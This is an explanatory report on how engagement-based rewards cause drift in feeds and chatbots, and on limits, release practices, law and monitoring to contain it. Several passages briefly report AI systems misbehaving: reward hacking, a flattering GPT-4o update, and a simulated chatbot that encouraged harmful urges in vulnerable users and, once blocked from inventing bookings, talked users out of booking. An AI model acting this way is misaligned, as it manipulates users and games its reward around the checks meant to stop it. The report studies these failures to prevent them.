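Stray and colleagues tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, X and Reddit from September 2024 to February 2025, a period that included the US presidential election. The sample was 9,386 people who kept a browser extension installed for at least a week. The extension left the control group's feeds unchanged and gave everyone else one of these rankings:

- *Uprank Bridging* moved up posts and comments that classifiers rated highly for qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
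- *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* also moved down insults, threats, fearmongering and moral outrage.
- *Challenging Stereotypes* replaced the most political fifth of posts with politically surprising ones, such as a conservative supporting a Democrat.
- *Diverse Approval* replaced political posts with ones that GPT-4o-mini predicted both Republicans and Democrats would find valuable, interesting and engaging.
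- *Add News* inserted posts from 95 reliable news outlets, up to 15% of what a user saw.

The polarisation index combined how warmly people felt toward each party with how comfortable they were having friends from it. The table gives the effects relative to the control group, with 95% intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

| Ranking | Polarisation, standard deviations | Facebook, minutes a day | X, minutes a day |
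|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 (−0.052 to 0.022) | −0.30 (−0.64 to 0.04) | 0.15 (−0.02 to 0.33) |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042 (−0.075 to −0.009) | −0.37 (−0.60 to −0.13) | 0.48 (0.31 to 0.65) |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 (−0.057 to 0.017) | −0.46 (−0.63 to −0.29) | 0.36 (0.19 to 0.52) |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 (−0.046 to 0.024) | 0.06 (−0.10 to 0.23) | −0.51 (−0.66 to −0.35) |
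| Add News | −0.044 (−0.077 to −0.011) | −0.38 (−0.57 to −0.19) | 0.19 (0.00 to 0.37) |

Across all five, polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations (0.003 to 0.051). The gap between people's warmth toward their own party and toward the other narrowed by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale, with an interval from a narrowing of 3.0 points to a widening of 0.1. About half of the estimated narrowing came from people feeling cooler toward their own party.

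People also reported worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations on the Neely index (0.014 to 0.062). The evidence for this effect is stronger than the evidence for the fall in polarisation, which would not be statistically significant after a strict correction for the ten outcomes the researchers planned to test. *Add News* reduced polarisation most but also worsened experiences most, so an operator who rewarded satisfaction would probably have rejected it.

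The paper's headline result is that time spent fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and rose by 0.32 on X, for all five rankings together. These figures almost exactly match the separate results for the two *Uprank Bridging* rankings and don't show the large fall on X under *Diverse Approval*, so the separate estimates are safer to rely on.

*Diverse Approval* came closest to a cross-group reward, and its effect on polarisation was too small to detect. This result is weak evidence against cross-group rewards, because nobody had systematically checked GPT-4o-mini's predictions against the views of real Republicans and Democrats. The replacement posts also came from a shared pool, so users may have missed the accounts they had chosen to follow.

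Only 3,739 people completed the final survey, although response rates were similar in every group. The extension worked only on computers, which probably weakened the effects, since most people use social media on phones. The scoring methods didn't learn from participants' reactions, so the experiment can't show what would happen if a system, or the people who write for it, optimized for one of these scores over many rounds.

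### Moving hostile posts up or down

The shorter experiment on X targeted only hostile political posts. According to the study's preprint, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024), a language model checked political posts for eight features, including partisan animosity, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisanship. A post with at least four counted as hostile. About one post in ten met that standard before the experiment changed anything.

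After three days with an unchanged feed, participants spent a week with either fewer or more of these posts, or in a control group.

| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Change in exposure | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth toward the other party afterwards, out of 100 | 2.1 (0.2 to 4.1) | −2.5 (−4.8 to −0.2) |
| Warmth when asked within the feed | 3.2 (1.2 to 5.3) | −2.6 (−4.5 to −0.6) |

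Both effects on warmth are about as large as the change Stray and colleagues found over several months, although their measure also includes feelings toward people's own party. Anger and sadness changed while people used the feed, but not in the survey afterwards.

Piccardi and colleagues found no significant effect on engagement and concluded that any effect was probably small. But their estimates are also consistent with a substantial loss. People who saw fewer hostile posts liked 4.15% of the posts they viewed, compared with 4.96% in the control group, a relative fall of 16%. The Decoder's article on the published version, *study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, reports that people with less hostile feeds did spend less time on X and give fewer likes.

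Based on the two experiments, moving hostile posts down seems to be the best-supported change so far. It reduced polarisation in the one-week test, and also in the six-month test as part of a ranking that promoted constructive posts and demoted toxic ones. However, the difference between that ranking and plain *Uprank Bridging* was not statistically significant.

### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

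Facebook's 2018 ranking change shows how a reward chosen to replace engagement can reproduce the same problem. According to Metz of CNN Business, people were commenting, liking and resharing less in late 2017 than before. Facebook responded by ranking its News Feed for "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, said the aim was to bring friends and family closer together and that he expected people to spend less time on the site.

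Facebook replaced one engagement reward with another that gave more weight to arguments. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal investigation based on internal documents, describes the points Facebook used to measure success. A like earned 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned 5, and a significant comment earned 30. Before adjustments for how well people knew each other, a post with 200 likes would earn 200 points, while one with 20 likes and 10 long, furious comments would earn 320.

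Facebook's researchers concluded that publishers and political parties were turning toward outrage and sensationalism. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had taken its posts from 50% to 80% negative. BuzzFeed's chief executive complained that divisive posts were spreading while its other content did poorly. Nieman Lab's *One year in, Facebook's big algorithm change* (2019) reported that an analysis by the tracking company NewsWhip found articles on divisive topics had become more prominent.

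Facebook's spokesman, Andy Stone, replied that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, and that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades. Lars Backstrom, a vice-president of engineering, said that people exploit any optimisation and that the company had a team to limit the damage. Stone's point is a fair answer to anyone who blames Facebook for polarisation in general, but it doesn't address the narrower charge that the new score rewarded angrier posts. The evidence for that charge is internal research and the accounts of political parties and publishers, some of whom had lost traffic, rather than a published experiment.

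*Ranking for Engagement* (Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, 2025) models how such a change could do harm. Each reader has an imprecise idea of some fact, such as the benefit of a vaccine, and tends to click on articles that are ranked highly or lean the same way as the reader. Readers like or share only articles close to their own view, and readers with extreme views do so more often. The parameter η sets how much extra weight a like or share gets, as in the popularity rankings that D'Ignazi and colleagues tested.

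Raising η in this model increases engagement, but it also moves readers' clicks toward extreme articles and away from the truth. If moderate and extreme readers were equally likely to like or share articles, raising η would still increase engagement, but it would reduce polarisation and misinformation because most readers' views are near the truth.

Germano and colleagues then used opinion surveys to look for an effect of the 2018 change. They compared how views shifted among people more and less exposed to Facebook.

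| | Italy | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Groups compared | People who did or didn't use the internet to form political opinions | Users of Facebook or of other social media |
| Responses | 26,558 | 11,234 |
| Share with non-moderate views before the change | 36% | 19% |
| Estimated increase, percentage points | 4.6 (1.3 to 7.9) | 7.2 (0.6 to 13.9) |

Affective polarisation in Italy also rose, by about 0.12 standard deviations according to the paper's table, although its text gives 0.9. The Italian survey didn't record who used Facebook, and Italy held a general election in March 2018, which may have affected internet users differently from non-users. Leaving out the months before the vote made the estimates larger, but the data still included the period after it. The American surveys came at irregular intervals. These results fit the model, but they concern people's opinions, so they can't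 confirm that Facebook's feed became more extreme.

### What a less extreme system costs, and who pays

None of these sources reports how much revenue a platform would lose, so the nearest substitute is time spent. In *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic*, the new ranking reduced time on Facebook by 0.37 minutes from an average of 5.6, or about 7%, and raised time on X by 16%. In the experiment described in ProMarket, hiding toxic posts cut time on Facebook by 9%. Facebook earned $86 billion in 2020, nearly all of it from advertising on Facebook and Instagram, so losing 1% of revenue would have cost it about $860 million.

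More time doesn't always mean users are better off. The extra minutes on X may include scrolling past unwanted posts, and some users might leave later. Stray and colleagues cite industry experience that people adjust to a new ranking in about three months, so their experiment probably lasted long enough to capture the direct effect on use. It was too short to show whether people leave over several years, or whether advertisers would pay more to appear in a calmer feed.

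People can spend less time on a platform without leaving it. After Facebook changed its ranking in 2018, time spent fell, but in tests that August the number of daily users mostly increased. A platform that rewarded retention would therefore have had reason to keep the new ranking, even though Facebook's own researchers blamed it for angrier politics.

Shareholders would bear any fall in advertising revenue, but publishers can lose much more. In the first half of 2018, traffic fell by 13% at BuzzFeed, 46% at Breitbart and 53% at the local news site Topix compared with the previous six months. The ranking change may not explain all of these declines. Users may also enjoy the new feed less, as the Neely index suggests. And a company that stops rewarding engagement while its rivals continue may lose users to them.

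Germano and colleagues propose spreading that cost with a tax on every like and share. A platform would then lose money on some of the reactions it now encourages, so its most profitable η would be lower. The tax would also apply to competitors, and regulators wouldn't have to judge which posts are false. A flat tax would fall on harmless reactions too, so they suggest charging more for subjects such as politics and health.

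An operator can limit its own losses in the same way. In spring 2020, Facebook stopped boosting civic and health posts for the comments and reshares they were likely to attract further down a chain of shares. Early tests had shown that this reduced false content. When staff proposed extending the change to other subjects, Zuckerberg said he wouldn't launch the extension if it materially reduced "meaningful social interactions" (MSI), the company's engagement metric, according to an internal memo quoted by Hagey and Horwitz.

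An operator should measure, for each subject, whether people with extreme views react more often or hostile posts earn more reactions. If neither is true, it can keep the engagement reward and the revenue. Otherwise, the best-tested option is to use a classifier to demote hostile posts and have people regularly check what it misses. Rewarding cross-group approval is worth trying with real ratings from both sides. Before that trial begins, the operator should set a limit on lost revenue, because Facebook's fix for false content stalled once it threatened the company's main measure of success.

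## Limiting how far updates can move the outputs

Even a carefully chosen reward has errors, so an operator can also limit how far updates can move the outputs, whatever the reward favours. Most of these limits give only narrow guarantees, and several fail if the operator compares each new version with the previous one instead of a fixed starting point.

### A fixed reference or a moving one

When training repeats, the operator can keep the KL penalty's original reference or reset it to the newest version of the model before each update. Resetting it lets small changes accumulate across updates, as in the earlier ten-round example, because each update begins with a penalty of zero.

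Suppose the extremity of outputs follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and each of five updates moves the mean by 0.5 in the same direction. The KL divergence between two such distributions is half the squared distance between their means, so each update produces a policy 0.5²/2 = 0.125 nats from the previous one. These five divergences add up to 0.625 nats. But the final mean is 2.5 from the original, so the final policy's divergence from the original is 2.5²/2 = 3.125 nats, five times that sum.

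A cap of 0.125 nats from a fixed reference would have held the mean within half a standard deviation permanently. With a moving reference, the same cap lets the mean move another half a standard deviation in every update. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give the general rule that i rounds of training at penalty strength b, with the reference reset before each, have the same optimum as a single round at strength b/i. Ten rounds at 0.5 therefore have the same optimum as one round at 0.05.

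Resets can still produce a better model. Ackermann and colleagues trained small models to summarise Reddit posts, using a reward model that had learned from a stronger one. They then used the stronger reward model to compare the summaries with reference summaries.

| Model | Win rate, fixed reference | Win rate, with resets |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 68.5% | 76.4% |
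| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 82.5% | 82.0% |

Ackermann and colleagues also tried weakening the penalty without resetting the reference on one model, Pythia 1B, but this did not match the results from resets. They think resets help because long training between them moves a model toward regions where small changes in its weights barely affect the reward and where the reward model is more accurate. On a second task, following general instructions, resets beat the fixed penalty for only the smallest of three models.

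This benefit matters when a reward model incorrectly predicts what people want, but it gives no protection when the model correctly predicts that people will click on sharper headlines. Ackermann and colleagues also warn that favouring such regions could backfire if the reward is wrong across a broad region. They saw no example of this, but a widespread liking for flattery might be one.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to failures in reinforcement learning, describes what typically happens when the penalty for moving away from the reference model is too weak. The reward climbs steadily, so the run looks successful, but the distance from the reference keeps growing and scores on held-out tests fall, usually between steps 100 and 300. The guide recommends keeping the original reference and either strengthening the penalty or stopping earlier.

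An operator can also use two penalties, one for distance from the last version and one for distance from the original. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) does this for image generators. In the normal example with a reward of a × extremity, the two penalties give

next mean = (b₁ × current mean + a) / (b₁ + b₂)

where b₁ is the price of distance from the last version and b₂ the price of distance from the original. With a = 0.1, b₁ = 0.5 and b₂ = 0.1, the mean reaches 0.17 after one round and 0.84 after ten, and it never passes a/b₂ = 1. Without the second penalty it would reach 2 after ten rounds and keep going. So b₁ affects only how fast the system moves, and b₂ determines where it stops. The image researchers caution that too strong a penalty for distance from the original slows learning.

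Some developers have dropped the KL penalty for tasks where a rule can check the answer, because the penalty slows training. Dropping it is riskier when a judge model supplies the reward. In one of Ackermann and colleagues' tests, a judge model graded answers to school maths problems. The trained model's accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9% without a penalty and rose to 55.5% with one.

### What a small KL divergence can hide

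KL divergence is an average over all outputs, so a large change in the frequency of a rare kind of output adds little to it. An update of 0.02 nats can move the mean of a normal distribution by at most 0.2 standard deviations, but it can raise the frequency of a rare kind of output from 0.1% to 1.2% if it changes nothing else.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, give an approximate price for making a rare output common. If its probability rises from q to a much larger but still small α, the cost is about

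α × log(α/q)

Raising an output's probability from one in a million to one in a hundred can add less than 0.1 nats of KL divergence, which is less than shifting a normal distribution by half a standard deviation adds.

Whether training makes such a change depends on the reward. Suppose an ordinary headline earns a reward of 1, and a rare fabricated one goes viral and earns 1,000. Raising the fabricated headline from one in a million to 1% of outputs adds about 10 to the average reward. At b = 0.5, the penalty for this change is less than 0.05. Kwa and colleagues prove a general version of this result for rewards whose errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than exponentially as its size grows. With such a reward, some policies earn an arbitrarily high reward with almost no KL divergence from the original policy, while being no better than it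 at what the operator wants.

The two reward models examined mostly appeared to give light-tailed scores, for which a small KL divergence limits the average reward. Raw counts of views or shares are more likely to cause trouble, because a few posts can attract most of the views or shares.

The divergence is also averaged over all users. If a chatbot's answers move by 3 nats for 2% of users and stay the same for everyone else, the overall divergence is only 0.06 nats. Such a low average could hide a policy like that of the simulated chatbot that encouraged harmful urges in a gullible 2% of users. An operator should therefore calculate the divergence separately for each topic and type of user, and measure the tail rate directly.

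### Anchoring the training data

Another way to hold a system near its starting point is to mix outside data into every round of training. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, works out how much this helps a language model that retrains on its own outputs. If λ is the share of the training data that the current model wrote, then

next model = (1 − λ) × outside data + λ × current model

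where each term is a distribution over possible next words. Subtracting the outside data from both sides shows that the gap between the model and the outside data shrinks by a factor of λ each round, so after t rounds it is λᵗ of its original size. With 20% outside data, a model that writes 50% sharp headlines, trained alongside outside data with 10%, would be at 23% after five rounds and 14% after ten.

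Hardt's equation assumes that the model's own outputs enter the training data unselected, but an engagement reward favors some outputs over others. The last column below adds the selection from the headline agent, whose audience multiplies the odds of a sharp headline by 1.25 each round. In the outside data, 10% of headlines are still sharp.

| Outside data in each round | Gap left after ten rounds, without selection | Sharp headlines in the long run, with selection |
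|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 5% | 60% | 78% |
| 10% | 35% | 58% |
| 20% | 11% | 29% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 13% |

A modest share of outside data stops runaway drift, as Wei and colleagues also found. But the system settles where the pull of that data balances the push from the audience, and that point can be far from the outside data. With 10% outside data, most headlines still end up sharp.

Hardt shows that recovery is much slower if the operator adds each round's data to a pool that keeps everything from earlier rounds. When 20% of each addition is outside data, the gap after t rounds shrinks roughly in proportion to t^(−0.2), so halving it takes 32 times as many rounds. If the operator instead uses only the latest outputs and 20% outside data, the gap halves about every three rounds. A growing pool also dilutes each round's selected outputs, so it should slow drift as well as recovery.

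Hardt gets a similar result for rankers that predict reactions. Suppose part of the reaction to a post, s, is independent of the ranker, and the rest is f times the current prediction, because a high prediction gives the post a prominent place. Retraining with a penalty δ on large predictions gives

next prediction = (s + f × current prediction) / (1 + δ)

If f is positive but less than 1 + δ, the prediction settles at s/(1 + δ − f). When f is the same for every post, the final order depends only on s, even if the ranker's influence is much larger. In Hardt's example, clicks that are 90% due to ranking and 10% due to quality still eventually lead to a ranking by quality.

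The penalty can change the order of posts when some benefit more from prominence than others. Take an informative post with s = 0.3 and f = 0.5, and an outraged one with s = 0.2 and f = 0.8. Without a penalty, they settle at 0.6 and 1.0, so the outraged post ranks higher. With δ = 1, they settle at 0.20 and 0.17, so the informative post ranks higher.

An operator can estimate the feedback strength, f, from three successive versions of a ranker. If the first update changes the predictions by 0.10 and the second by 0.08 in the same direction, the ratio is 0.8, and f is 0.8 × (1 + δ). A ratio above 1 means that the changes will keep growing with each retraining unless the operator raises δ. The estimate works only if s and f stay constant between updates.

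In Hardt's paper, "stable" means independent of the model, so something stable can still be harmful. If people enjoy outrage whatever the ranker does, retraining will converge on outrage. The outside data also has to remain independent of the model, which excludes articles by publishers who have adapted to the ranker and web pages that earlier versions of the model wrote.

The anchor also has to cover each kind of conversation, because a language model learns what to write in each context from examples of that context. A collection of encyclopedia articles does little to anchor relationship advice. This may be why Williams and colleagues' standard safety examples had so little effect on their chatbots even when they made up 75% of the training data. An archive of reviewed answers that the system gave before the engagement reward was introduced, sampled to match current topics, would probably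 be a better anchor.

### Rules that force variety

A platform can limit its ranker's influence by reserving part of each feed for material the ranker would not otherwise select. In the opinion model from De Pasquale and colleagues, when one in five recommendations is random, the two groups of users have average opinions of about 0.1 and 0.9 instead of 0 and 1, which reduces the distance between them by a fifth.

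In the model, engagement is the user's opinion multiplied by the position of the content shown. Without variety, a user at 1 who sees content at 1 has an engagement of 1. If one item in five is random, the user's opinion and the content both average 0.9, so engagement averages 0.81. Users near 0 hardly engage in either case. Overall engagement therefore falls by about 18%, nearly as much as polarisation does. De Pasquale and colleagues found the same trade-off when they simulated 100 users for 30 rounds and averaged the results over 200 runs.

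How much random content reduces engagement depends heavily on the model's definition of engagement. De Pasquale and colleagues acknowledge that people also engage with content that offends or enrages them, and for such users the reduction could be larger or smaller. In Jiang and colleagues' simulations, a little randomness sped up drift, so variety doesn't always reduce it.

Much random content will bore the user. A better method is for the ranker to guarantee each viewpoint a minimum *exposure* and choose the items from that viewpoint that the user is most likely to want. Exposure weights each item by the chance that the user sees it. If users see the four items in a list with probabilities 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, the last item is a quarter of the list but gets only an eighth of the exposure. If the rule counted items instead, the ranker could satisfy it by putting the required variety at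 the bottom of the list.

Guaranteeing every creator the same minimum exposure can reserve space for material that few people want. In De Pasquale and colleagues' example, one creator appeals to most of a platform's 210 users, a second mainly to a group of ten, and a third to almost nobody. If every user sees their favourite, the second creator gets under 5% of the exposure, and creators below about 10% tend to leave. Guaranteeing each creator 10% reduces the immediate value of users' recommendations by about 13%, and more than three quarters of that loss comes from showing the third creator. Setting each minimum in proportion to demand keeps the second creator without promoting the third. Guaranteeing every political viewpoint a share has the same weakness, since it can reserve space for the most hostile ones.

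The ranker doesn't have to meet the minimum in every list. De Pasquale and colleagues describe a controller that tracks exposure over a longer period and raises the scores of any group that falls behind:

adjusted score = score + γ × shortfall

Suppose political news from outside a user's usual sources should get 20% of the week's exposure. By midweek it should have had 10%, but it has had 6%. With γ = 5, every such item gains 5 × 0.04 = 0.2 points until the category catches up. The ranker can then show most of these items when the user is most likely to want them, which reduces the loss of engagement.

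### Caps, ceilings and filters

**Capping the reward** prevents a single viral output from dominating training. If every reward lies between 0 and R, then at the optimum of the KL-penalised objective, no output can become more than exp(R/b) times as likely as it was under the reference. With R = 1 and b = 0.5, the limit is about 7.4. A cap also prevents the failure that Kwa and colleagues found, because the fabricated headline can no longer receive a reward of 1,000. But the limit is relative to the current reference. If the operator resets the reference to the latest model before each of five rounds, an output can become up to 7.4⁵, or about 22,000, times as likely as it was under the first reference.

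A cap on the weight works the same way. When an engagement score between 0 and 1 has a weight of 0.1 in the total reward, engagement can change the odds between two outputs by at most 22% at b = 0.5. The cap doesn't prevent changes to the rest of the reward, as when OpenAI's combined update weakened the signal that had been restraining sycophancy. Some training methods also undo the cap by rescaling the rewards for each prompt to the same spread. If several answers are equally accurate, a tiny difference in predicted clicks then becomes the whole training signal. Meta used a related limit for its social chatbots, a ceiling on how often the reward model may rate a new version above the old one.

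**Ceilings on the tail rate.** The operator can instead maximise engagement on the condition that no more than, say, 1% of outputs are extreme. To enforce this limit, training subtracts a penalty from the reward of each extreme output. The penalty rises after every round in which the tail rate exceeds 1% and falls back toward zero when the rate is lower. This is the variety controller in reverse, and both are forms of *constrained optimisation*. At b = 0.5, cutting the tail rate from 3% to 1% requires a penalty of about 0.56 per extreme output.

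The ceiling only limits extreme outputs that the labeller recognises. Suppose 3% of outputs are extreme, and the labeller misses a fifth of them, or 0.6% of all outputs, because they share an unfamiliar style. Those outputs are not penalised. If readers give them the same advantage as sharp headlines, they will make up about 5% of outputs after ten rounds, while the measured rate stays below the ceiling. An overall ceiling of 1% also allows a rate of 5% for one fifth of users and zero for the rest, so each large group of users needs its own ceiling.

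**Filters on the training data.** Removing extreme examples before training is simpler, but drift can continue below the filter's threshold. Suppose a perfect filter removes everything beyond 2 standard deviations in the earlier example, where the unfiltered mean rises by 0.2 standard deviations every round.

| Rounds | Mean without the filter | Mean with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
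| 20 | 4.0 | 1.6 |
| 50 | 10.0 | 1.9 |

The filter keeps outputs from exceeding 2, but they cluster just below that level. If an operator sets the threshold at the worst acceptable output, the typical output is likely to approach it. Operators therefore need to combine a filter with something that reduces the reward for the outputs it lets through.

### Movement on a scale that no limit covers

The limits in the last part apply to named scales, but a reward can push outputs along several scales at once. Suppose hostility and flattery are independent, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the audience rewards both equally. Developers often adjust b during training to hold the KL divergence near a target. If the target is 0.5 nats, the policy can move one standard deviation in total, and the reward is highest when hostility and flattery each rise by 0.71. If the operator then blocks any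 increase in hostility, the whole movement goes into flattery, which rises by 1.0 instead of 0.71.

With b held constant, blocking hostility in this example does not change the rise in flattery. In a real system the two scales would probably not be independent, so the substitution could be stronger or weaker. Similarly, in Williams and colleagues' booking simulation, the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking after a filter stopped it from inventing bookings.

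A longer list of scales helps only with problems that someone has thought of. The KL divergence from a fixed reference covers every kind of change, but it doesn't distinguish harmful changes from useful ones and can miss rare outputs, so an operator should use both. When the divergence grows but none of the scales shows a change, people should read the outputs whose probability has risen most.

### Releasing an update and withdrawing it

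A new version may behave differently with real users than it did in training, so developers should release it in stages. Suppose a chatbot has a million conversations a day, and an update doubles the share of extreme ones from 1% to 2%. Releasing the update to 1% of conversations adds 100 extreme conversations a day, while a full release adds 10,000.

Each stage should end once people have checked enough outputs. If a random sample of 300 outputs contains no extreme ones, the true rate is probably below 1% (with 95% confidence). To show that it is below 0.1%, the operator needs a sample of about 3,000 with no extreme outputs. The reactions collected during a stage should stay out of the training data until the version has passed, because otherwise a failed version can influence later ones.

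Before each release, the operator should write down what result would trigger a rollback. Under a rule such as "roll back if the tail rate is more than 10% higher than in the previous version", the limit rises whenever the tail rate does. Twenty releases that each raise the rate by just under 10% can take it from 1% to 6.7% without breaking the rule. A fixed limit, such as 1.5%, or a comparison with one preserved version prevents this. If the operator later decides that a higher rate is acceptable, it should raise the limit openly and record the reason.

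To be able to undo an update, the operator has to keep a copy of the earlier version's model weights, instructions, stored memory, scoring coefficients and filters, because a change to any of these could have altered the outputs. The operator should practise restoring that copy. Restoring it won't undo changes in how people behave. Users who found activists' accounts through X's ranked feed kept following them after the ranking was removed, and producers who learned to write sharper posts may go on doing so. The operator also has to remove the withdrawn version's logs from the training data, or the next update will be trained on them.

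Someone should have the authority to stop or reverse a release even when its engagement figures are good, and their pay shouldn't depend on those figures. When OpenAI released its flattering GPT-4o update, good test results had outweighed the testers' doubts. An update that breaches a limit should stay off until someone has explained the breach, even if no one has proved that the update causes harm.

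A system like Cursor's, which can update every five hours, could produce more than 30 versions a week, too many for anyone to review properly by hand. Software can apply the fixed limits, and each week the responsible person can review the total change from the preserved version.

### What the law requires

Few legal duties deal with feedback loops directly, and the clearest one doesn't yet apply. Article 15(4) of the EU's AI Act, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, covers high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. The article sets no limit on drift, but it requires developers to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the system's later inputs, and to address any such loops with suitable measures.

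According to the National Law Review, high-risk systems include those for employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, and AI inside regulated products such as medical devices and machinery. The 2024 Act also lists systems intended to influence elections or how people vote, which could include some agents that write campaign messages. An ordinary social feed, shopping recommender or general chatbot is not high-risk merely because it learns from engagement.

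The EU postponed these duties in 2026. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). By October, only the quality management standard had appeared out of the technical standards meant to help companies comply. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) also identifies legal shortcomings in Article 15's robustness provisions.

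The EU's Digital Services Act is more relevant to large social platforms. As adopted in 2022, its Articles 34 and 35 apply to online platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission has designated as very large. Article 34 requires these services to assess systemic risks at least once a year, and before launching features likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The risks include negative effects on civic discourse, elections, public health, minors and mental well-being, and the assessment must consider how recommender systems contribute to them. Article 35 requires reasonable, proportionate and effective measures in response, which can include testing and changing the recommender. These duties don't apply to smaller platforms or to chatbots outside a designated service.

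Under these articles, the company decides what an acceptable update is. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more exact procedure for medical devices that use AI. A manufacturer can submit a *predetermined change control plan* with its application to sell a device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without a new application for each one. The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), calls for a description of the planned changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their effects.

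An earlier version of the guidance, transcribed in Innolitics' *2024 FDA Guidance* (2024), covered both automatic and manual device updates and required acceptance criteria to be set in advance. *Small Change* (Baumhardt, 2025) says the changes must generally stay within the device's intended use. Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* lists further elements of the 2025 guidance, including rollback criteria, monitoring in real use, and checks that an update hasn't worsened anything it wasn't meant to change. Manufacturers must also assess the changes individually and in combination, which might have helped with GPT-4o.

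The procedure also includes a fixed reference. A manufacturer using one common route to the US market must show that its device is substantially equivalent to an existing one. According to the 2024 text, if the existing device has a change control plan, the manufacturer must compare its device with the version that the FDA cleared or approved before any changes under the plan. A series of small authorised updates therefore can't change the standard for the next product.

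The plans are optional and cover only medical devices, and the FDA is still deciding how to regulate devices built on generative AI. In an August 2026 discussion paper, it asked for views on how to assess such devices before sale and monitor them afterwards (FDA, 2026). But a company that runs a feed or a chatbot could voluntarily write the same kind of plan. Its plan might allow weekly retraining on a stated set of reactions, as long as the tail rate stays below 1% in every large user group and the KL divergence from the original model stays below a stated limit. Any new reward signal, higher engagement weight or change of reference model would need a new review.

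## Detecting drift while the system keeps learning

A limit on extreme outputs helps only if the operator notices when the system approaches it. As the system retrains, its users, their questions and sometimes the judge model also change, so monitoring has to show both how far the outputs have moved and why.

### What to freeze and what to refresh

An operator can combine five measurements, each with a different blind spot.

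| Measurement | What a rise in extremity suggests | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| The latest version's answers to a fixed set of prompts | The system has changed | Topics and users missing from the prompts |
| A fresh sample of live outputs | Users are receiving more extreme material | The cause |
| A frozen early version's answers to the fresh prompts | Users are asking for different things | Changes in users that the system itself caused |
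| The gap between ordinary users and a long-term holdout group | Months of updates have changed what people see or do | Effects that also reach the holdout group |
| The judge's scores for old outputs that people have labelled | The judge has changed | The judge's mistakes on new kinds of output |

Suppose 2.0% of a chatbot's live answers were extremely flattering in January and 3.4% were in June. The operator gives the June prompts to the January version, and 2.6% of its answers are extremely flattering. If the same judge scored all three sets of answers, the change in users' prompts accounts for 0.6 percentage points of the rise and the updates to the chatbot account for 0.8.

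OpenAI uses a similar replay to forecast how a new model will behave. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations up to a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. For 20 kinds of misbehaviour across three releases, the forecasts had a correlation of 0.91, on a logarithmic scale, with the rates after release. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the true figure was 35. Most of that error came from differences between the replay software and the live product. An operator should replay both the old and the new version in the same software rather than compare a replay with live logs.

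Freezing a version is difficult for an operator that rents its model from another company. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) tested a Claude model in June and again in August under a name that Anthropic documents as a fixed snapshot. One part of the measured bias had halved, while another was exactly the same. The weights may not have changed, but the software that runs a model also affects its answers. Because saved text can't change, the operator should also save the early version's original answers.

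For a ranker, the operator can archive a pool of candidate posts, then run the old and new rankers on both that pool and a fresh one. If the old ranker picks more hostile posts from the fresh pool than from the archived one, producers are probably supplying more of them.

Replay can't show how months of use affect people, so the operator also needs a holdout group. Platforms sometimes keep the old algorithm for such a group but retrain it on everyone's data. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) calls the resulting error "symbiosis bias". If the new system leads users to click on more extreme posts, those clicks also train the holdout group's ranker, and the gap between the groups understates the drift. In a simulation in *Confounding is a Pervasive Problem in Real World Recommender Systems* (2025), sharing data this way harmed the control group's recommendations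 for as long as the test ran.

The holdout group's model should therefore stay frozen, apart from urgent safety fixes. A frozen ranker eventually goes out of date, so some of the gap will arise because it wasn't trained on new topics. Freezing the model also can't prevent the holdout group from seeing posts by producers who have adapted to the new ranker.

### Adding up small changes

Suppose an operator scores 2,000 outputs a week. At first 2% are extreme, and the rate then rises by 0.15 percentage points a week. The sampling error is √(0.02 × 0.98 / 2,000), or 0.31 points, for one week and about 0.44 points for the difference between two weeks. A difference usually has to be at least 1.96 times its error to count as significant, but the average weekly rise is only about 0.3 times its error. An operator who compared each week with the last would find a significant rise in about one week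 in 20, against one in 40 if nothing were changing, even though the rate would reach 5% after 20 weeks.

The *cumulative sum* test, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds up the evidence instead:

S = max(0, previous S + z − 0.5)

Here z is the difference between this week's rate and the original 2%, divided by 0.31. Subtracting 0.5 stops chance variation from building up, and the sum never falls below zero, so a run of good weeks can't offset a later rise. The operator investigates when S passes 5. If every week's result matched the true rate exactly, the sum would develop like this:

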